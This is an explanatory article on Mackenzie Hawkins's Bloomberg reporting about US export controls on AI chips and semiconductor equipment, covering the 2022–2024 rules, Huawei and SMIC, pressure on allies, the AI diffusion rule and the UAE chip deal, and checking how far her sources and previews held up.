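# Mackenzie Hawkins's reporting on AI chip export controls and US–China competition

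## Hawkins's career and the export rules she covers

Mackenzie Hawkins, whose byline also appears as MacKenzie, is a journalist who has covered semiconductors, industrial policy and technology competition between the United States and China for Bloomberg News. Much of her work concerns export controls, which forbid sending a product abroad or require a government licence to do so. Since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep the strongest AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, out of China. The American firm Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a contract chip manufacturer), makes them.

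US officials have argued that China could use advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. However, export controls also cost American chip companies sales and may push China to build its own chip industry. Successive administrations have changed the rules many times. The Trump administration placed new restrictions on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to supply large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The restrictions target remote access, the use of chips over the internet from another country, which earlier controls had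 left largely unrestricted.

### From municipal bonds to chips

Hawkins studied ethics, politics and economics at Yale University, where she was editor in chief and president of the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News. She interned at the Sacramento Bee and Politico, and in 2021 at Bloomberg in Washington, where she covered Congress. Bloomberg hired her in July 2022 to cover the bond market on its municipal finance team (Roush, *Bloomberg hires Hawkins to cover the bond market*, 2022). She then moved to covering economic policy on Capitol Hill and in the Biden administration, according to an undated notice on Talking Biz News, a trade site for business journalists. In March 2024, she moved to the technology team to cover semiconductors and industrial policy (Roush, *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg*, 2024).

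By then she was already writing about chips. She started with public funding for the industry and turned to national security later. Fortune, which reprints some Bloomberg stories, lists her August 2023 article on slow hiring at American semiconductor firms. The slow hiring was a problem for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and research in the United States. In January 2024 she and Ian King wrote about the timing of the first big factory grants, and two days later she and Courtney Rozen wrote about a plan to make cloud companies report foreign clients who develop AI. In early March she wrote two stories on export controls, one with Jane Lanhee Lee and one with Cagan Koc.

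The first big chip rule came out in October 2022, three months after Hawkins joined Bloomberg to cover bonds. Besides the hiring story, her 2023 bylines include a piece on a Federal Reserve study and, in The Japan Times, articles on long COVID, a proposed tax deal with Taiwan and the removal of the speaker of the House. None of these is about export controls. Neither outlet's list is complete, so an earlier story may exist. Still, her statements about the 2022 and 2023 rules are best read as later accounts by someone who took up the beat after they were in force.

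By June 2025 Hawkins was living in Hong Kong and covering technology and geopolitics, according to the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in the episode *The Big Gulf AI Deal That's Divided the White House* (2025). Her post as of late 2026 is unconfirmed. As of August 2026, the newest of her stories listed by Fortune was a 1 November 2025 article, written with Josh Xiao, on Nvidia's hopes of selling its Blackwell chips to China. Fortune republishes only part of Bloomberg's output, so that date is weak evidence of when she last wrote. Many of the listed stories have co-authors. Jenny Leonard shares the byline on four of the fifteen stories from April 2024 onwards, including the January 2025 report on the Biden administration's last limits on Nvidia's exports.

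### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, described the bureau's procedure in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024.

BIS keeps a list of controlled products, each with technical parameters. If a chip meets the parameters and the buyer's country falls under the control, the exporter must apply for a licence. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the application. If they disagree, they can escalate the case through interagency committees and finally to the president. An executive order gives BIS 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it to the president.

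An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends heavily on the policy officials use to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Under "case-by-case review", they judge each sale on its facts, with no presumed answer. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200, a strong Nvidia accelerator, along with equivalent and weaker chips, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, as Roy reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). The new policy came with strict conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence after the change, but they had a better chance of getting one.

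Even that chance depends on having staff to process the paperwork. Licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction at BIS threatened the president's own goal of selling more AI chips abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). Overseas enforcement is even more thinly staffed. Hawkins told Bloomberg's podcast that the number of US export control officers working around the world, who can visit a data centre and check whether the chips are still there, was in the "very low double digits".

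A second instrument is the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the government usually refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on it. In 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced semiconductors. The list's weakness is that it applies only to the organisations named on it. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, was already listed when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

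Foundries in Asia make nearly all advanced AI chips, so neither instrument would do much if it covered only goods made in America. BIS therefore also claims authority over foreign-made products whose makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Under this "foreign direct product" rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory ships to a Chinese customer can need a US licence. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips made for Huawei, and in 2022 it applied it to AI chips in general.

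### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS began drafting the first of the chip rules in spring 2022 and released it on 7 October. It issued the rule in "interim final" form, which let it enforce the controls before the public comment period ended, in part to prevent buyers from stockpiling. The rule covered advanced computing chips, the supercomputers built from them, and the machines that make advanced chips. It required licences for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers or for the production of advanced chips in China, and it restricted how Americans could help such production. BIS reviewed applications for China under the presumption of denial.

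Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard accelerator, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link of 600 gigabytes a second. A chip below either threshold did not need a licence, so Nvidia continued selling to China by making two chips, the A800 and the H800, with the link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

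BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 with two more rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment. The chip rule dropped link speed as a test and instead relied on a chip's computing power, both in total and per unit of silicon area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too.

Hawkins told Bloomberg's podcast that the 2022 rule barred exports of top Nvidia chips to China without a licence. A year later, she said, the Biden administration added "around forty countries" because of the risk of diversion, in which chips sold legally to one buyer or country are moved on to a forbidden one. Controls that had targeted one rival now extended to third countries. Much of what Hawkins later covered grew out of this change, including the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, since rescinded, which sorted the whole world into three tiers of access.

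### Why the H100 was barred and the H20 was not

The 2023 chip rule uses two measures. **Total processing performance** is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Halving the length makes the numbers less precise but typically doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same and a company cannot lower it by quoting the speed at a different precision. **Performance density** is that score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. It is meant to stop buyers from getting around the first limit by using a larger number of small but efficient chips.

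The thresholds form two bands. A data-centre chip is in the upper band, and needs a licence for China, if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The lower band covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and those that score at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter can notify BIS of a planned sale of these chips, and BIS has up to 25 days to say whether the sale can proceed without a licence. GAO counted 66 applications under this procedure in roughly its first year.

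With the specifications of the two Nvidia chips, the sums are short:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Total processing performance (speed × 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Position under the October 2023 rule | Upper band: licence needed | Below both bands |

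The H100 scores more than three times the main limit. Nvidia made the H20, which it announced for China in November 2023, by switching off computing cores on an H100 until the resulting chip scored below the threshold. The H20 scores 32 points below 2,400, where the lower band begins. Because it scores above 1,600, it would still have been restricted if its density had reached 3.2, but its density is 2.9.

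On this measure the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's power, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. Running a finished model often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which neither number in the rule measures. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the standard H100. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than running models. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, then approved sales that August.

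AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had less success with the same approach. Hawkins and Lee reported in March 2024 that it had designed a weaker chip for China, but that US officials judged it still too powerful.

### What her stories rest on

Hawkins's reporting draws on anonymous officials and executives, draft regulations, company filings, letters, and trade and planning records. Readers can check some of these sources much more easily than others.

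The most common source is "people familiar with the matter". Hawkins (2024) relied on them in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* to report that restrictions could come as soon as the following week. Readers cannot tell who these people were or whether they had a stake in the plan. They can check a forecast that includes a date, however, and BIS published new controls on 2 December 2024, five days after the story. Reports of plans without a date are harder to judge, because they may have been accurate when published even if the rule never appears. For example, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) included the usual warning that the rule was not final "and could still change".

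Reporting on a written draft is easier to verify, because other reporters can find the document. In March 2026 Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required American permission for almost all AI chip exports, and cautioned that officials might shelve it. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) credited Bloomberg with the news and added, from its own source, that the draft was 129 pages long and was the sixth version. About a week later, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which runs the interagency review of new rules, showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the measure, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. That public entry proved that a draft had existed, but did not show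 what was in it.

Filings and records can be checked at the source, but they cover narrower questions. A listed company's filings are public, and false statements in them carry legal penalties. Members of Congress tend to release their letters, while companies mostly do not release the letters they write to agencies. Trade records show what a shipper declared, which a smuggler would falsify. A planning approval for a data centre shows that someone meant to build it and perhaps which chips they hoped to install, but not whether the chips arrived.

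In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. Bloomberg had reviewed her prepared remarks, according to Taipei Times (2025). Hawkins recalled on Bloomberg's podcast that she and colleagues in Kuala Lumpur called the ministry for details and learned that it was retracting the Huawei part of the speech. The story became one about Malaysia backing away. In Washington, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already cited the speech as evidence that Chinese AI technology was spreading abroad. Hawkins called 3,000 chips a "super small number", a fraction of what a mid-sized data centre needs.

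## Chip factories, Huawei and pressure on US allies

Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China achieves little if Chinese factories can make equally good ones. So since October 2022, US export controls have covered chipmaking machines as well as chips. Many of Hawkins's 2024 stories are about whether those controls were working and whether other governments would match them. The main test was Huawei, which designs its own processors and has them made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

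### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Chip manufacturing generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres in 2018, so the chip was old by world standards, but US officials had hoped to stop China from reaching that generation.

*U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) reported that SMIC had made the chip with machines from two California companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. It cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond to requests for comment, and Applied Materials declined to comment. Bloomberg had reported the previous October that SMIC also used equipment from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns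 onto silicon.

Both supporters and critics of the controls could cite the story. China evidently still needed foreign machines to make its best chips, so cutting off the supply could hurt its chipmaking. But some of the sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 ban, and a ban on sales doesn't remove machines already in the factory. Using them to make a chip for Huawei was a separate legal question, because BIS had required licences for many such chips since 2020. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said SMIC had "potentially" violated US law.

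Commerce officials also said they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bloomberg that without the company's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, "the yield is going to kill you", meaning that too few of the chips would work for high-volume production. The Dutch government had not licensed those machines for sale to China.

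The next month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo dismissed the chip in a CBS interview. "It's years behind what we have in the United States," she said, as Hawkins and Diaz (2024) reported in *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*. She was talking about Huawei's phone, not replying to the story about American machines. Her description still held in late 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's next flagship phone and found another 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. That left Huawei about five years behind TSMC, according to Fortune (2024).

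Fortune (2026) reported that the gap was still about five years in May 2026. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, forecast that month that the company would start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 using its own technique, called LogicFolding, potentially without the most advanced equipment. So far, SMIC has advanced further than Washington wanted but has not caught up.

### The Intel and Qualcomm licences

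In *Huawei’s licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*, Hawkins and Wasson (2024) reported that the Biden administration had withdrawn permission for Qualcomm and Intel, two of Huawei's remaining American suppliers, to sell it chips for phones and laptops. The Financial Times had broken the news earlier that day in May 2024. The evidence was much firmer than for the March story. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, confirmed the decision on the record, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it had withdrawn "certain licenses". Clarke reported in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* that both companies then disclosed the revocations in regulatory filings.

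McCaul called the move key to preventing China from developing advanced AI, which is hard to believe given the products involved. Qualcomm could sell Huawei only chips for older 4G networks, and had already said that business would soon shrink to nothing. Huawei shipped about five million desktop and laptop computers a year, roughly 2% of the market.

### How many AI chips can China make?

By 2025 the argument had moved from Huawei's phones to its Ascend accelerators, China's best AI chips. On Bloomberg's podcast that June, Hawkins compared two estimates of supply with one of demand. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, had told senators that China could probably make about 200,000 advanced chips a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China would make around 380,000 of its most advanced AI chips, and expected "multiple millions" the following year. TechInsights estimated that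 Chinese customers had wanted about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2024. Based on those estimates, Chinese factories could meet about an eighth to a quarter of demand, or less if demand had grown since 2024.

Hawkins pointed out that Lutnick had not defined "advanced chips", which could include phone processors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, clarified this at a congressional hearing on 12 June, saying Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

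The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Kessler gave one year's production capacity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used industry sources to estimate how many finished accelerators Huawei could build from the silicon available to it. Its estimate was 750,000 to one million of the Ascend 910C model, Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Some of Huawei's silicon came from outside China. Hawkins cited a reported 2.9 million chips that Huawei had ordered from TSMC through an intermediary that the US government later sanctioned. Each 910C contains two such chips, so the order could supply well over a million accelerators, before allowing for faulty chips. She said TSMC had not commented on the number but was cooperating with a US investigation.

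The estimates also depend on which component runs out first. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SemiAnalysis later identified this memory as China's main weakness, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million 910C accelerators. SemiAnalysis expected them to use up the stockpile by the end of 2025. It projected that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce two million stacks the next year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, far fewer than the "multiple millions" it had forecast earlier.

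The newer figures are projections too. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, deliberately assumed a very high output: 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still calculated that Huawei's total computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is growing too. The think tank was arguing for keeping the export controls, so assuming a high output for Huawei weakened its own case.

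Hawkins did not choose between the estimates. She said policymakers in both administrations took it for granted that China was a serious competitor and wanted to know when it could make enough good chips to export them in quantity. In her account, US restrictions on chipmaking equipment were a large part of what still held Huawei back.

### Why the controls need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

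Some of the machines in a chip factory come from companies outside the US. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam. If Washington restricts only American companies, Chinese factories can buy from foreign suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023, but these were less strict than the American ones.

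The widest gap between US and allied rules was in servicing. The 2022 US rules barred American engineers from servicing some chipmaking machines in China, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still do much of that work. These machines quickly lose the precision they need without regular maintenance, so a servicing ban could degrade the ones SMIC already owned, which a sales ban could not.

South Korea matters because it is China's second-largest foreign source of chipmaking materials and parts, after Japan, and its companies make some chipmaking tools. In April 2024, *U.S. pushes South Korea to follow its lead and tighten export controls* (Hawkins and Kim, 2024) reported previously unpublished details of an American request. US officials wanted South Korea to restrict equipment and technology for making logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM, the standard type of working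 memory, more advanced than 18 nanometres, which would match the American rules of 2022. They hoped for agreement before a G7 summit in mid-June. South Korea hesitated, according to the article's unnamed sources, because China was its largest trading partner and its big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had operations there that Beijing could punish.

Japan faced a more direct threat. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that Beijing might cut off minerals that carmakers need. The sources were again anonymous, and China's foreign ministry responded only with a general statement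 against politicising trade. But China had suspended rare earth exports to Japan before, in 2010, after a clash in disputed waters.

Washington could also threaten to use the foreign direct product rule to control Japanese and Dutch machines that contained even a little American technology. Both governments considered this draconian. But Bloomberg's sources had said in July that the US planned to exempt them, as Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported. That must have weakened the threat.

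American toolmakers were also pressing for an agreement. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, wrote to the Commerce Department that controls without allied support were harming US companies. Leonard and colleagues noted that those companies were still selling large amounts of equipment to China, where customers were stockpiling less advanced machines ahead of new rules.

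Some of the reporters' unnamed sources said the Biden administration was confident of reaching a deal with Japan by the end of 2024, but in December neither Japan nor the Netherlands had publicly promised to match the new American controls. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) later reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* that, according to two senior Biden officials, the administration had reached a handshake agreement with the Dutch to limit maintenance in China, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the election. Trump's officials then took up the same request with both governments.

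In April 2025, Japan announced controls on more than ten semiconductor-related items, including some testing equipment and annealing machines, to take effect on 28 May. China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025).

### The November preview and the December rule

The comparison below checks point by point Hawkins's 27 November preview against the December 2024 rules. It draws on her preview, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) and Bloomberg's report on the rules, which Stars and Stripes (2024) reprinted.

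| Hawkins's preview | Rules of 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Some of Huawei's suppliers go on the Entity List, but not CXMT | BIS listed several suppliers and left out CXMT and the toolmaker Pengjin |
| More than 100 other listings, mostly toolmakers | 140 additions, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies |
| Some additional types of chipmaking tool | 24 types of equipment and 3 types of software |
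| Some limits on high-bandwidth memory | Controls on US and foreign memory, with a licence exception for some of it |
| Japan and the Netherlands exempt from the foreign direct product provisions | Exemptions for countries able to impose such controls themselves |

She had also reported that the US would sanction two SMIC factories. Hawkins and colleagues later wrote that Biden had effectively blocked shipments to some SMIC sites but allowed case-by-case review for others. Some Trump officials feared that SMIC could buy tools for a permitted factory and use them in a blocked one.

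The preview was right on nearly every point that can be checked against the published rules. Shares in the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron rose as much as 10% on the news, and those of its compatriot Kokusai Electric 23%, because investors had feared worse. How severe the rules were depends on the comparison. Bloomberg measured them against earlier drafts and stressed what was missing, while CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* measured them against the controls already in force, counted eight major changes and called them "a bombshell".

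The exemption did not cover toolmakers in South Korea and Singapore, which had not aligned their controls with Washington's. Those toolmakers needed US licences unless their governments adopted equivalent rules, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. The omission of CXMT also mattered because Huawei would come to depend heavily on it for memory. Hawkins and colleagues reported that Biden officials had seriously considered blocking CXMT from American technology but gave up because Japan objected.

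BIS also delayed compliance with some of the controls until 31 December. Samsung reportedly shipped seven million memory stacks in the month before the restrictions took effect, more than half of the stockpile that SemiAnalysis described.

### China's mineral ban

Beijing retaliated on 3 December, the day after the rules came out. It banned in principle the export to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened checks on graphite. The chip and defence industries use several of these materials. Toyota had feared similar restrictions, but China directed these at the United States, which had written the rules.

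In November 2025, China suspended the ban for a year as part of its trade truce with the United States. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* noted that the two governments described the deal differently. The White House said it meant the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023, but China's notice suspended only the December 2024 ban and did not mention the export licences China had required since 2023.

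In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate clause banning dual-use exports to American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Earlier that month, China had also extended its pause on rare earth restrictions by two months, ahead of an expected meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Beijing can therefore bring the restrictions back at short notice.

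### Chip-design software and TSMC's waiver

BIS can restrict exports without publishing a rule, by writing to individual companies that certain sales now need a licence. In May 2025 it sent such letters about sales to China to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before a foundry makes it, so the letters affected Chinese designers whichever foundry they used.

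A letter takes effect quickly and without public comment, but outsiders may learn its terms only from the companies that receive it. It is also easy to withdraw. BIS lifted the software restrictions in early July, after about six weeks, as part of a trade understanding with Beijing. The December 2024 rules had also restricted design software, but only when the exporter knew the customer would use it to design advanced chips for production in China or certain other countries.

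That September Hawkins and Heesu Lee reported that the US was withdrawing TSMC's waiver for shipments to China. The waiver, known as validated end user status, let TSMC's factory in Nanjing receive controlled American equipment and supplies without a licence for each shipment. Withdrawing it gave Washington more control over a foreign company's factory in China, but had little direct effect on AI accelerators because the factory makes older generations of chips. The waiver ended on 31 December 2025. TSMC said the next day that it had received a one-year licence, which let the factory keep running but made TSMC dependent on annual American approval.

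### Factories in the United States

The CHIPS Act was meant to reduce the dependence on Asian factories that makes all these negotiations necessary. Hawkins followed its $39 billion in factory grants from announcement to contract. In April 2024, Hawkins and Diaz reported that the Commerce Department had allocated nearly 85% of the money and more than 600 companies had expressed interest. Those allocations were mostly preliminary. After Trump's victory, officials hurried to turn them into binding agreements, she reported in a story reprinted by the trade publication Transport Topics. Lutnick showed why they had hurried when he said of the finished contracts at his January 2025 confirmation hearing, "I can't say that I can honor something I haven't read."

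Intel's award is an example of how much a grant could change after it was announced. The government announced up to $8.5 billion in March 2024 but signed for up to $7.86 billion that November. The reduction was connected to a separate programme worth up to $3 billion for making military chips, which Hawkins and Ian King had reported in September. Intel also delayed the opening of its planned Ohio factory to 2030 or later. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the unpaid grants and the military funding into a stake of about 10% in the company.

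In October 2024 Hawkins reported that the yield at TSMC's factory in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's US business, gave the figure in a webinar, and a person who attended told Hawkins. It was the company's own number and covered only early production. Still, it countered a common doubt about whether American workers could match Taiwanese quality. It did not show how much production in Arizona cost, or whether Arizona could produce enough to replace much of Taiwan's output.

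### Chip tariffs

Trump has preferred tariffs to subsidies for bringing chip factories to the United States. His administration opened a national security investigation into chip imports in April 2025, and that August he threatened a 100% tariff, with exemptions for companies that build in America. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, with broad exemptions, including for chips that go into American data centres. It fell mainly on chips that pass through the United States on the way to other countries, such as Nvidia's H200s for China. Trump left open the possibility of a wider tariff on semiconductors, with relief for companies that invest in US production.

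Older types of Chinese chips fall under a separate trade case. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative set a new tariff on them at zero until June 2027, when it is due to rise to a rate not yet announced. Existing 50% duties on Chinese semiconductors remained in place. The last confirmed change to the broader tariff plan was in January 2026, so its status in late 2026 is uncertain.

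## From worldwide limits on AI chips to the Gulf deals

Factory subsidies and tariffs are meant to influence where companies make chips. In its last days in office, the Biden administration also tried to control where in the world companies could use them. Hawkins reported on that plan before its release and later covered its repeal and the deals with individual countries that followed.

### The AI diffusion rule

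Hawkins and Leonard (2025), in *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*, reported that the administration was about to limit sales of AI chips to most of the world. Their unnamed sources said the rule could come as soon as Friday, 10 January. BIS published it the following Monday. The AI diffusion rule, as it became known, sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
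|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | None |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 per country |
| 3 | China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, about two dozen in all | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The reporters described the tiers correctly, and their main figures match the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). They also knew that the rule would cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The published rule controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

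Their story left out some provisions that softened the rule. A buyer could receive up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap to 100,000. But the presumption of denial also covered companies based in third-tier countries, wherever their data centres were, so a Chinese company could not get around the rule by building in Malaysia.

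BIS set the national cap at 790 million points of total processing performance, the same measure it uses to decide whether a single chip needs a licence. An H100 scores 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. A country that bought more powerful chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them.

### The way around the caps

Companies could avoid the national caps by becoming validated end users, which meant accepting American security conditions in return for advance approval. The conditions covered buildings, computer networks and staff, and Hawkins and Leonard reported that applicants would also have to meet human rights standards. The national version of this status let a company build in a specific country, with a ceiling equivalent to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The universal version was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and covered data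 centres almost anywhere outside the third tier.

Hawkins said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June 2025 that the administration had set the caps low enough to push companies such as Microsoft and Oracle to accept the security conditions, because their large projects would otherwise exceed the caps.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. An American company with one million identical chips, for example, would need to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 across the whole second tier, but no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would need more than 1.4 million worldwide.

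The 7% limit was therefore hardest on companies that wanted to expand mainly in one country. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, was planning a huge data-centre expansion in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis calculated that Oracle would far exceed the limit, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. To comply, Oracle would have had to build less in Malaysia or much more elsewhere.

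### Lobbying and repeal

The rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, so Donald Trump's new administration had almost four months to change it. Hawkins said companies and governments competed for influence throughout that period. Nvidia and Oracle were among the strongest opponents, though a couple of technology companies supported some provisions. Nvidia had argued in January that the rule would threaten growth and American leadership without reducing misuse.

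Some governments objected because the caps were too small for their plans. Others had no large projects but resented being in the same tier as countries they considered less trustworthy. The European Union complained that the rule divided its single market. Ten of its 27 members were among the 18 allies, and the other 17 were in the second tier, although Hawkins said on the podcast that only "a couple" of EU countries were.

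Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, travelled to Washington in March, in part to lobby for easier access to Nvidia chips. During the trip the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. Saudi Arabia was also lobbying, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued against making the rules too lenient.

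In early May, Bloomberg's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the administration would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's shares closed up more than 3% on the news. The Commerce Department announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before the compliance date. Bloomberg's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025) reported that officials might negotiate with countries individually instead. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The earlier licence requirements for China and about forty other countries, including the UAE, remained in force.

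### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The first sign of what individual deals might look like came the same day. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The sources were anonymous and stressed that the terms could change. The New York Times had already reported some of the details.

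The story counts both actual chips and H100 equivalents, which makes its numbers easy to misread. Three years of imports at 500,000 a year come to 1.5 million actual chips, and G42's fifth would be 300,000. But the reporters also wrote that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Over three years, both figures can be right only if each new chip is equivalent to three to five H100s, so the H100 can't have been Nvidia's "current best offering", as the story called it. The sources also said G42 would get around four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed, which fits the rule's ceiling of 320,000 chips for a company with national status.

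Two days later, Malay Mail (2025) carried a report, based on two sources, that gave the same figures of 500,000 chips a year and 100,000 for G42, and said the agreement could run until 2030. The report supports the quantities Hawkins and her colleagues reported, but the length of the deal remains uncertain.

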